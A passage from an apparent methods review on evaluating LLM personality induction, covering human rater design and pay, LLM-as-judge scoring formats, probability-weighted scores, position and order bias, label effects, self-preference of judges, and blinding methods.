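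A pilot comes next, using answers that won't appear in the main study. The individual disagreements in a pilot are more useful than the agreement rate, which is what researchers usually report. If raters split over whether cancelling a family trip is careless or adventurous, the criteria need to be clearer on that point. A pilot can also change the design. In the debate study, Bhandari and colleagues first tried assigning traits on a continuous scale, but switched to "high" and "low" because the values were ambiguous for both the speakers and the evaluators. Good agreement in a pilot doesn't guarantee good agreement later, so it also helps to give all raters some of the same answers in the main study.

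Pay and working hours affect how carefully people read. Wei and colleagues' raters worked seven-hour days and took two days to rate 450 test questions, or just under two minutes a question. At $0.30 a question, they earned about $9.60 an hour. Ranking paid $0.50 for a set of four answers. If each answer has 250 words, reading a set once takes over four minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A rater who read everything would then earn about $7 an hour, and less after counting the time spent deciding. Ranking may therefore have paid less per hour despite its higher rate per item, which would give raters a reason to skim.

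Paying by the hour would remove that incentive. Shorter sessions would also help. Molchanova and colleagues gave their raters batches of 20 texts, but a set of four answers is several times as long as one text, so a ranking batch should probably contain fewer than 20 sets. Researchers can check for fatigue by repeating a few of the morning's sets in the afternoon and seeing whether the rater ranks the answers the same way.

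### Setting up the judge

The rating format affects how many calls the LLM judge needs. With four methods and 300 questions, single scoring takes 1,200 calls and pairwise comparison takes 1,800. Showing the judge each pair in both orders is a common way to reduce position bias (a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears), but it doubles the pairwise total to 3,600. A full ranking takes only 300 calls, but the judge has to compare four answers at once.

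In a pairwise comparison, the researcher also has to decide whether to allow ties. A judge that can't declare a tie must pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, so something irrelevant may determine its choice. However, allowing ties lets the judge use them to avoid difficult choices. Human raters and the judge should have the same options, because allowing ties changes how often two evaluators would agree by chance.

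Licht and colleagues avoided the problem by using the judge's probabilities. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If the judge gives "Text 1" a probability of 52% and "Text 2" 48%, the result is nearly a tie, even though the judge would print "Text 1".

The same idea works for single scores. Instead of taking the most probable rating, the researcher averages all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

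score = sum of (rating × its probability) ÷ sum of the probabilities

The division corrects for any probability that the judge gives to words other than the ratings. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% probability of a 5, 35% of a 4 and 5% of a 3. The weighted score is 4.55. Another answer, with a 95% probability of a 5 and 5% of a 4, scores 4.95. A judge that always prints its most probable rating would give both answers a 5. Wei and colleagues used their judge this way, so weighted scores might have separated some of the answers it left tied.

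This method has some limits:

- Some judges are so confident that weighting changes little. Licht and colleagues found this with Llama-3.3-70B, whose scores stayed bunched around a few values.
- Companies that sell access to closed models reveal few of the probabilities or none. With GPT-4o, at least one of the nine possible ratings was missing from the top 20 words for over 90% of texts. The missing ratings must have been improbable, and GPT-4o's results were still comparable to those of the open models.
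- The scale should use single digits, because some models write a number such as 85 in two steps.
- Asking for an explanation first can distort the probabilities, according to earlier work that Licht and colleagues cite. The judge prompt from Deng and colleagues does ask for one, so anyone who wants weighted scores would do better to drop that instruction.

If the probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can let the judge's ratings vary randomly and average several of them. This estimates the same quantity but takes more computation.

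The judge should preferably come from a different developer than the models it assesses, since it may favour text like its own. When Wei and colleagues checked their new benchmark, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the questions because GPT-4o had written them. In the debate study, Bhandari and colleagues also told their judges that humans had produced the conversations. But a judge from a different developer can still be wrong. Jayakumar and colleagues chose Gemini because an OpenAI model had written the poetry answers, and Gemini still labelled most of the extraverted ones introverted.

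"Repeated runs" can mean that the judge rates the same answer again or that the models write new answers. Rating the same answer again shows whether the judge's ratings are stable, but a judge that always picks its most probable rating will pass this test almost automatically, even if the rating is wrong. Having the models write new answers shows whether a method works reliably or did well by chance. Izawa and colleagues averaged their results over five runs and let the models' word choices vary randomly, so their averages account for differences between answers.

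The judge also needs a trial before the main study. Bhandari and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 essays with known Big Five labels before relying on it for the debates. A simpler option is to give the judge the same practice items as the raters. If it misjudges items that trained raters get right, the researcher can correct the prompt before paying for thousands of ratings.

### What identical wording leaves different

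Giving the raters and the judge the same wording is worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that they apply the criteria in the same way. Wei and colleagues gave both the same descriptions of each trait. Molchanova and colleagues went further and gave both exactly the same instructions for detecting personality, but the judge's scores still differed from the raters' average by 1.77 points for neuroticism, compared with 0.44 for openness, on a scale from −2 to +2.

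In the study by Wei and colleagues, the people also ranked answers, while the judge scored them one at a time. The invented results below for answers A to D show how much this difference matters.

| Quality of the answers | Judge's scores for A, B, C, D | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All four are strong | 5, 5, 5, 5 | A, B, C, D |
| All four are weak | 2, 2, 2, 2 | A, B, C, D |
| Three are strong and D fails | 5, 5, 5, 1 | A, B, C, D |

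The ranking uses the same set of ranks each time, so it can't show whether all the answers were good or all of them were bad. The scores show this, but they hide small differences between answers with the same score. Counting the judge's ties as disagreements would make the judge look worse than it is, and leaving them out would remove most of the evidence about the best methods.

People who see four answers together may also judge each one by contrast with the others. A mildly careless answer can look responsible beside three much more careless ones. An LLM judge that scores each answer separately can't make this comparison, so it must rely on the wording of the scale and what it learned in training about which answers deserve a 5.

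The people and the judge also assessed the low poles differently. For an unconscientious persona, the people looked for carelessness, whereas the judge rated conscientiousness, with a 1 counting as complete success. The judge may give a 1 to an answer that describes a lovely evening with friends and never mentions the deadline, because it shows no sign of conscientiousness. A person looking for carelessness would probably rank that answer below one in which the speaker remembers the deadline and decides to ignore it.

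Researchers can remove these mismatches by asking the judge about the low pole directly and having it rank the same sets of answers that people rank. They can also keep the single scores and ask people to score their first and last choices from 1 to 5 after ranking each set, which shows both the order of the answers and their general level.

### What the scalar-constructs study found

Giving people and the judge the same task makes their verdicts easier to compare, but the format that suits people best may not suit the judge. Licht and colleagues tested this with three qualities that vary by degree: fear in 334 survey answers about immigration, negativity in 935 campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in 3,499 statements from US congressional hearings. Online workers had compared the texts in pairs, giving 6,489, 9,489 and 38,348 comparisons respectively.

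To turn the comparisons into a score for each text, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every text a strength, z, and assumes that the chance of text i beating text j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ))

Two texts of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. If one is stronger by 1, it should win about 73% of the time. The researchers chose the strengths that best fitted the workers' verdicts and treated those strengths as the correct scores.

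They then tested five open models from 2024 as judges. Each model scored texts from 1 to 9 and also compared pairs of texts in both orders. The researchers converted the comparisons to scores with the same Bradley–Terry method. They ran both formats with zero and with five examples in the prompt, and measured the results on 100 texts from each collection.

Pairwise comparison beat ordinary single scoring, in which the judge prints one number. Judges tended to reuse a few ratings, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But when the scores were weighted by probability, single scoring did as well as pairwise comparison or better. The table shows how closely four of the judges matched the human order when given five examples.

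| Judge | Fear: weighted scores / pairs | Negativity: weighted scores / pairs | Grandstanding: weighted scores / pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.61 / 0.36 |

The advantage is smaller than these correlations suggest. For the largest Qwen model, both formats matched the workers' individual verdicts 77% of the time for fear, 81% for negativity and 67% for grandstanding. Pairwise comparison was also better at estimating how far apart the texts were, with a smaller typical error for fear and grandstanding across all four judges in the table. That may be partly because the human scores came from pairs too. Still, a researcher who cares about the size of differences shouldn't conclude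 that weighted scores are always better.

Examples often made as much difference as the format. With five examples, the smallest Qwen model's correlation for fear rose from 0.63 to 0.81 in single scoring. Examples chosen to illustrate particular points on the scale were not consistently better than examples picked at random. Personality researchers might therefore be able to use a handful of answers from the pilot as examples, with the scores that people gave them.

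Some of the judges' apparent mistakes were probably errors in the workers' verdicts. The researchers selected texts about immigration that the judges and the workers had ordered very differently, and asked four new people to compare them. In the vast majority of cases, the new verdicts were closer to the judges' order. This is only modest evidence, because two of the four people were study authors.

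How far these results apply to personality is uncertain. Licht and colleagues warn that they may not extend to qualities such as the anxiety in users' messages, which is close to neuroticism. Their texts also varied widely in strength, whereas the best induction methods produce answers that nearly all get top marks. Weighted scores might separate those answers, or the judge might put nearly all its probability on a 5 for each one, and then only a direct comparison could reveal a difference. A researcher could find out by testing both formats on a few hundred answers that people have already ranked.

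Another option is to train a small judge on human comparisons. After training on 2,000 pairs, DeBERTa-v3-large, a model far smaller than most LLMs, reached correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted judges. A panel that ranks 300 sets of four answers produces 1,800 pairs, which is close to that total but gives only 180 pairs per pole if the sets are split evenly across ten poles.

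### Choosing a format

To pick the best of several methods, people should rank answers to the same questions, or compare them in pairs if the answers are long. The judge can do the same or give weighted scores. If the budget is small, it makes sense to let the judge screen the methods first and have people compare only those it can't separate. The 2024 rankings support this approach, since people there disagreed with the judge only about methods with close scores.

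Tracking a persona's strength over time requires single scores, because a mean rank also depends on the methods it is compared with. Scores can also shift if the judge changes, and companies update and withdraw closed models. Researchers should keep the judge's prompt, examples and version the same, and have it rescore the same old answers each time. If those scores rise, the judge has become more generous, which probably accounts for some of any apparent improvement in the new answers.

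Single scores also suit a search for failures, as long as someone looks at the individual answers. An average of 4.8 could mean that every answer was good, or that one in twenty failed badly. The judge should rate expression, fluency and fit separately, with a "can't tell" option, and people should then read the answers with low marks. They should also read a random sample of the others, because the low-scoring answers can reveal the judge's false alarms but not the failures it missed.

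## Randomising the order of responses

Position bias can affect people as well as LLM judges. If one method's responses always come first, a judge that favours the first response gives that method the same advantage on every question, so adding questions doesn't help. Varying the order helps because the advantage no longer always goes to the same method.

### A simple model

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into a strength z for each response, needs only one extra term to include position. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version that dates from 1977:

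P(i beats j when i comes first) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(zᵢ − zⱼ + b))

When i comes second, b changes sign. A positive b therefore favours whichever response comes first, and a negative b favours whichever comes second.

Suppose two answers are both meant to sound extraverted, and one is stronger by 0.4. The table shows how often the stronger answer wins with no position bias, with a bonus of 0.5 for being shown first, and with a bonus of 2.2.

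| First-place bonus (b) | Better answer comes first | Better answer comes second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 47.5% | 59% |
| 2.2 | 93% | 14% | 54% |

If the first answer gets a bonus of 0.5, a researcher who always put the better answer second would conclude that it was slightly worse. Averaging the two orders gives the better answer a win rate of 59%, close to the unbiased 60%.

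Averaging the results from both orders is less accurate when the bias is strong. It treats the two answers equally, but it makes the judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. For example, a judge with a bonus of 2.2 picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. *OSCAR* (2026), which proposes a correction for this problem, calculates that such a judge would appear only about 36% as sensitive as it really is.

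Judging each pair in both orders also lets the researcher separate quality from position. Suppose the better answer has an advantage of 0.4 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. The better answer's log-odds are then 0.9 when it comes first and −0.1 when it comes second. Half their sum is 0.4, the difference in quality, and half their difference is 0.5, the bonus. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that one order isn't enough, because log-odds of 0.9 could also come from a quality difference of 0.9 and no bonus. Most judges give a verdict rather than a probability, so the estimate needs many pairs.

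Cai and colleagues show that with three or more responses, a researcher can sometimes estimate the bias without repeating any pair. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and picks the first response each time. No ranking of the three responses could explain those choices, but a preference for whichever response comes first would.

### Choosing the orders

The simplest approach is to draw a fresh random order for every question and every rater, as the web page in the IRIS study did. The methods won't appear in each place exactly equally often, but the resulting error is usually small. With a bonus of 0.5, the better answer wins about 24 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so showing it first on 55% of questions instead of 50% would raise its win rate by only 1.2 points. Researchers can avoid this error by giving each method each place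 equally often. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use their memory of users, balanced its comparisons this way.

Randomising removes a method's systematic advantage but leaves noise, which lowers agreement between raters. Suppose two raters both have the strong bias of 2.2, and answer A is better than answer B by 1.5. Without the bias, each would choose A 82% of the time, and they would agree about 70% of the time. If each rater sees a separately randomised order, agreement falls to about 55%, because A often comes first for one and second for the other. If both see the same order, agreement rises to about 75%, but only because both favour the answer shown first. Giving every rater the same order can therefore make a panel look more reliable than it is.

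Showing an LLM judge every pair in both orders removes much of this noise and measures the bias. The researcher then has to decide how to handle conflicting verdicts. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) gave a response one point if it won in both orders and half a point if the verdicts split. Discarding split verdicts exaggerates differences. In the example with a quality difference of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.5, the better answer would win 69% of the remaining pairs if the two verdicts were independent, compared with 59% when split verdicts count as half.

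Four responses have 24 possible orders, which is too many to run for every question. A set of four orders can give most of the benefit of running all 24, depending on which ones are chosen.

| Set | Orders | What it balances |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rotation | ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC | Each response appears once in each place |
| Balanced square | ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB | Each response appears once in each place and comes before each rival in two of the four orders |

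In the simple rotation, A comes before B in three of the four orders. Each response still has the same average position, so the mean ranks are fairly safe from order bias, but a count of how often A beats B could be biased. The balanced square fixes this with the same number of orders. Each response also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once, so no method always benefits from following a weak rival. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise proposes designs that reduce the effect of order at no extra cost over rotation. It warns that these designs average a judge's preferences without correcting them, so more stable results aren't necessarily fairer or more accurate.

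For human raters, a researcher with 300 questions could randomly assign 75 to each order. An LLM judge could rank every set in all four orders, which would take 1,200 calls, compared with 3,600 for judging every pair in both orders. The orders need to differ. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) found that averaging over several orders helped a judge check lists of answers for factual accuracy, but repeating the original order brought little or no comparable benefit.

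### How often judges reverse their verdicts

Most recent measurements of position bias come from tasks other than judging personality, and they vary widely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles, keeping the summaries to similar lengths. Four LLM judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, without ties. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict on 24% of pairs when the order was swapped, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on up to 53%.

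A reversal rate should be reported with the direction of the reversals, which shows whether a judge is biased towards one position or merely undecided. A judge that chose at random would reverse itself on half the pairs without favouring either position. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a strong position bias when the article came before the summaries, choosing whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs and whichever came second in both orders on only 1%.

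Judges tended to favour the summary next to the article in the prompt, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after. This held in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. A personality judge's prompt is laid out similarly, with a question and a trait description beside the answers. Moving the trait description from the top to the bottom might therefore change which answer the judge favours, though nobody seems to have tested this.

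The range was even wider for research proposals. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 11 judges compare 500 pairs of AI-generated proposals in both orders, with ties allowed. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders only 45.0% of the time, while the other ten judges ranged from 70.6% to 92.5%. GPT-4o was also the judge in the IRIS study, but there it scored answers one at a time.

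The most consistent judge, Qwen3-Max, was not the most accurate. Its consistency was 92.5%, and it matched the experts' verdicts about 67% of the time. Kimi K2 was less consistent, at 83.8%, but matched them about 70% of the time. Even GPT-4o matched them more than 60% of the time, compared with about 51% for random guessing. Reversing the order of the responses also barely changed the judges' accuracy rankings, which had a correlation of 0.94 between the two orders.

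Judges are usually less consistent when the responses are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found this with GPT-4, which tended to favour the first response, while ChatGPT tended to favour the second. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges on answers to 650 questions. The judges were inconsistent on 7% to 28% of pairs when six models of differing ability wrote the answers, and on 25% to 57% when one model wrote them all. The best induction methods also produce answers of similar strength, so judges comparing them may be inconsistent at rates closer to the 25% to 57% range.

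The closeness of two responses doesn't fully explain reversals. Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs with reversals were barely more similar in wording or structure than the others. In machine translation, *FiRE* (2026) found that position bias was partly separate from how difficult an example was for people.

The same judge can also reverse its verdict much more often on one task than on another. GPT-4o-mini did so on 28% to 46% of the pairs of summaries, depending on the layout, but on 78.7% of the pairs in one collection of long outputs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a judging model on replications of political science studies and found that its reversal rates were almost equal in two of them, 8.8% and 8.5%, but that it favoured a different position in each. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's bias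 on one task and use that figure to correct its results on others.

In the political science test, the researchers also repeated 493 comparisons without changing anything, to check how much of the inconsistency was random. The judge picked the same winner 98.6% of the time, so random variation would account for only a small part of the reversals. Any study that runs both orders could add this check by repeating some comparisons in the same order.

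### Ties and ranked lists

In the study of summaries, adding a tie option on its own increased total disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. When the article came first, the option raised GPT-5-mini's disagreement rate from 27% to 39%. The model now picked opposite winners in the two orders on only 13% of pairs, but on another 26% it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

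Allowing ties worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary on each criterion. Using ties and analysis together reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either. However, much of that consistency came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders in more than half the comparisons, and chose the same summary both times in only 9% to 29%. A study of personality methods should report both figures, because a judge that nearly always declares a tie is consistent but doesn't help to choose between methods.

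Allowing ties also changes how consistent a judge would be by chance. A judge that chose at random, picking the first response 40% of the time, the second 40% and a tie 20%, would reach the same verdict in both orders 36% of the time. *mimeo* (2026), which had LLM judges compare answers that imitate particular experts, therefore does not use 50% as its baseline for consistency.

Judges that rank whole lists are also sensitive to order. This matters for a persona study covered later, in which judges ranked four responses at once. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small open models rank lists of 25 films or books for particular users, presenting each list in 20 different orders. On average, two rankings of the same list put between 79% and 85% of pairs in the same order (converted from the published correlations).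 This rose to between 86% and 90% when each ranking combined three rankings of the shuffled list.

Treating positions evenly isn't enough to make rankings consistent. On the film lists, one correction method in that study gave films in every position a similar chance of reaching the top five, but two of its rankings agreed on only 56% of pairs, barely better than chance.

In a task closer to personality, Labroo and colleagues asked models to write at five levels of qualities such as humour, politeness and assertiveness. They initially presented all five responses to an LLM judge in random order and had it rank them at once, but the judge ranked the first response last too often. They then switched to comparing pairs in both orders. Randomising had stopped this bias from favouring any one level, but the bias would still have added noise to every ranking.

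There is little direct evidence about order bias in judging responses written in character. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), which tests how consistently models keep to an assigned persona, found order bias in a sample of its judge's verdicts, mainly in low-confidence verdicts. In the study of imitated experts, the judges most consistent in choosing which answer better matched the expert were not the most consistent in choosing which answer was better overall. A judge that seems reliable on general quality may therefore need a separate check on personality.

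No one seems to have published reversal rates for Big Five expression, so researchers will have to measure their own. Running 200 pairs in both orders takes 400 calls. If the judge's choice changed with the order in 30% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, which is small enough to tell a fairly stable judge from one that mostly follows position.

### Order effects inside a rubric

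A judge that scores one response at a time has no response order to randomise, but its prompt may still list the possible scores or several criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of these lists matters. The researchers gave six open models a description of each score from 1 to 5, in ten orders that put each score in every position twice. A judge with no position bias would choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

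When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the summary listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias. Averaging scores over the ten orders, instead of using scores from the usual order, changed the top-rated response on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the material.

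In the usual order, 5 always comes last, so a judge that favours the last option will give ratings that are too high. PersonalityBench's combined score partly corrects for this because it subtracts the ratings of low-pole answers, so an equal rise in both poles' ratings cancels out. But it can't correct for a rise that pushes more high-pole answers to the maximum rating.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the scores made almost no difference. Adding examples of a very low and a very high score reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders also brought the scores closer to human ratings, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, whereas repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so a researcher could shuffle the list three times.

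The order of criteria matters as well. Xu and colleagues had the judges rate stories on six criteria or summaries on four, all in one prompt. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score changed with its place in the list, by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. This is another reason to rate expression, fluency and fit in separate prompts. The order of factors in a personality prompt, such as friendliness and assertiveness for extraversion, might also affect scores, but Xu and colleagues didn't test such lists.

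### Order effects in people

People seem to have weaker position bias than many LLM judges, at least when they compare two responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators slightly favoured the later response, by 5.1%. The researchers suggest that this response may have made a stronger impression because the annotators had read it more recently. In the study of research proposals, experts saw the two proposals in random positions. They chose the first 44.4% of the time and the second 45.0%, and otherwise declared a tie or rejected both.

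Opposite biases in different people could cancel out in totals like these. A better test is to show people the same pair again in the reverse order. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, did this with a random 10% of its pairs, and both the people and the LLM judge gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. Human raters may remember their earlier answer, so the repeated pair should appear well after the first.

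Feng and colleagues found much lower consistency among 20 graduate-level raters. Their verdicts conflicted across the two orders on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from different models, and on 33.2% when one model wrote both. But different raters saw each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people, and we can't tell how much of the conflict the order caused.

All of this evidence concerns pairs. Someone who ranks four long answers might judge the rest against the first, or read the last one less carefully. Researchers can check for such effects if their software records the order in which the answers appeared. If the order is random and position has no effect, the answers in each position should have an average rank of about 2.5. With 300 rankings, chance alone would usually keep each average within 0.13 of that. If the answers shown first had an average rank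 of 2.2, the raters would very probably be favouring whatever they read first.

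## Hiding which method wrote each response

Randomizing the order of responses stops one method from always benefiting from its place on the screen, but evaluators may still know or guess which method wrote a response. Researchers can hide the method's name, the model's name, features of style that reveal the method, and the trait the response was meant to show. The names are easy to hide. Style is harder to hide because evaluators judge personality partly from it, and so is the target trait because evaluators can't rank responses for extraversion, for example, without knowing that is the trait they are judging.

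### Labels and the key

To hide the methods' names, a program gives the answers to each question neutral labels, such as A to D, and reshuffles the labels for every question. If NPTI's answers were always labeled B, a rater who noticed that they often read like shouting would soon expect this from every answer labeled B. The program records which label stood for which method in a separate file, the key. Nobody should open the key until all the rankings are in and the researchers have decided which ones to discard, for instance because a rater clicked through too quickly.

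A judge's prompt can also reveal the method through a file name such as "npti_extravert_017", or through a heading such as "baseline" or "ours", which hints at the method the researchers hope will win. An answer might name the trait itself, for example by beginning "As an extraverted person", so it helps to search the answers for trait words before anyone rates them. If the comparison involves different models, the search should also cover model and developer names. An LLM judge should see each item in a new conversation, because if it wrote one of the answers earlier in the same conversation, that answer is in effect labelled as its own.

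### What visible names do to LLM judges

The simplest way to test a name's effect is to change the name and leave the text alone. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three then judged the 30 posts with no labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels. The table shows how often Claude picked its own post as the best of the three.

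| Label on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes they won |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Claude (true) | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT (false) | 54.2% |
| Gemini (false) | 18.5% |

The posts were the same in every row, but the rivals' labels changed along with Claude's. When Claude's posts had the Gemini label, ChatGPT's had the Claude label, so part of the drop reflects a rival's gain. Across all the judges, false labels often reversed the posts' ranking and moved vote shares by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by at most 1.2 points out of 10. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because the judges voted repeatedly on only ten titles.

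A judge that can see model names may favour one because it is the judge's own or because it has a good reputation. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when the posts were unlabelled, but only 11% when it could see the true labels, so it was not favouring its own name.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two influences by not naming any models. They gave ten LLMs a pool of 200 ready-made sentences about events, styles, characters and settings, and asked each to select the 20 most useful for building a story. The same LLMs then rated the unlabeled selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. For each judge, they built 40 pairs, matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated almost equally. They showed every selection once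 as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. The actual source of the selection made almost no difference (0.02 points). In a follow-up with research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so a label can raise some scores while lowering others.

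Even a file name can change a judge's score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) submitted four human-written documents to three recent LLM judges under six names, such as "Document.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored every combination of document and name 152 times. The name typically shifted scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but the effect depended heavily on the document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. Researchers therefore can't correct for a label by subtracting its average effect from every score.

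Nobody seems to have tested whether labels affect personality ratings. A label effect of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale. IRIS beat P² by 2% of the range in the judge's scores on PersonalityBench, so even a third of that label effect could reverse their order.

### Self-preference without names

Hiding names doesn't make a judge impartial towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 medical questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were anonymous and shown in random order. The judges were told not to work out which model had written which answer.

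A judge may put its own answer first simply because it is the best. The researchers therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it 4.2 on average, the model's self-preference is 1.2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places, with an overall average of 1.22.

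For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the rankings with the model's name on every answer. Hiding the names did not reduce self-preference, which averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. These figures measure how far models rank their own answers above the consensus, but not whether they are wrong to do so. A model may sometimes be right about its own answer, and the doctors' own blind review was still incomplete.

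Chae and colleagues got a different result in the part of their study without labels. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. With those two included, an advantage of 0.18 points remained, but it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis let self-preference vary between judges.

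Both studies controlled for quality by comparing several judges' verdicts on the same item, so quality control probably doesn't explain why their results differ. The more important difference is what the judges read. A model judging its own medical answer might favour the answer's length, layout, reasoning or view about treatment. A selection of ready-made sentences contains none of the model's own prose. The selections still had a recognisable pattern, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind one 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, but the judges didn't favour that pattern. Self-preference in the medical study therefore most likely came from the writing or the medical opinions in it. This isn't certain, because judges ranked eight answers in one study and rated single items in the other.

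Changing the style alone may not be enough. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answers against rivals'. The study focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it.

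The researchers then had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. Self-preference rose, although they had expected it to fall further. Once the styles matched, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with.

Self-preference is a bigger threat to comparisons of models than to comparisons of methods. The four methods that people ranked in the IRIS study all ran on the same Llama model, and the judge, GPT-4o, wrote none of the answers. Self-preference could still have had an indirect effect in the 2024 study, where ChatGPT both wrote the trait descriptions for P² and judged the results, but nobody has tested this. When a study compares models, it is safer to leave out each judge's ratings of models from its own developer, as Contreras did. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own developer 1.27 places higher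 than outside judges did, although this figure includes each judge's own answer.

### What people expect

People's ratings also depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 participants one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first saw a web page that described their model as better than it was for a third of them, as worse for another third, and accurately for the rest. Before using the model, those who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one.

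Everyone then completed three tasks with their model, such as drafting a message for a job application. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. GPT-5 scored the finished work. The scores depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on them. How much people changed their minds about the model was closely related to whether it had met their expectations, but barely related to the quality of the work.

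These participants rated a model they had worked with, whereas persona raters read a few finished answers, so the effect on rankings could be smaller or larger. It would still be sensible not to tell raters which method the researchers invented. The researchers' students and colleagues may already know, which is a good reason to recruit elsewhere. Morabito and colleagues also reviewed suspicious submissions without seeing which description each participant had read, and replaced ten participants before analysing the results. Researchers can handle careless rankings the same way.

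Whether to tell raters that an AI wrote the answers is a separate decision. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and LLM judges both trust the same content more when it is labelled as human-written. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels biased people's judgments of faulty arguments more than LLMs' judgments. Raters who know that a machine wrote every answer may score all of them lower, but this shouldn't favour one induction method over another.

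### Style as a signature

A rater may learn to recognise a method from the way it writes, even when every name is hidden. Wei and colleagues print three methods' answers to five questions, and some of the answers drop the final g from words such as "walking". The table gives an example from each answer that does this.

| Target | Simple prompt | NPTI | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | none | "thinkin'" | "walkin'" |
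| Conscientious | none | none | none |
| Extraverted | none | "makin'" | "bustin'" |
| Neurotic | none | none | none |
| Closed | none | "writin'" | none |

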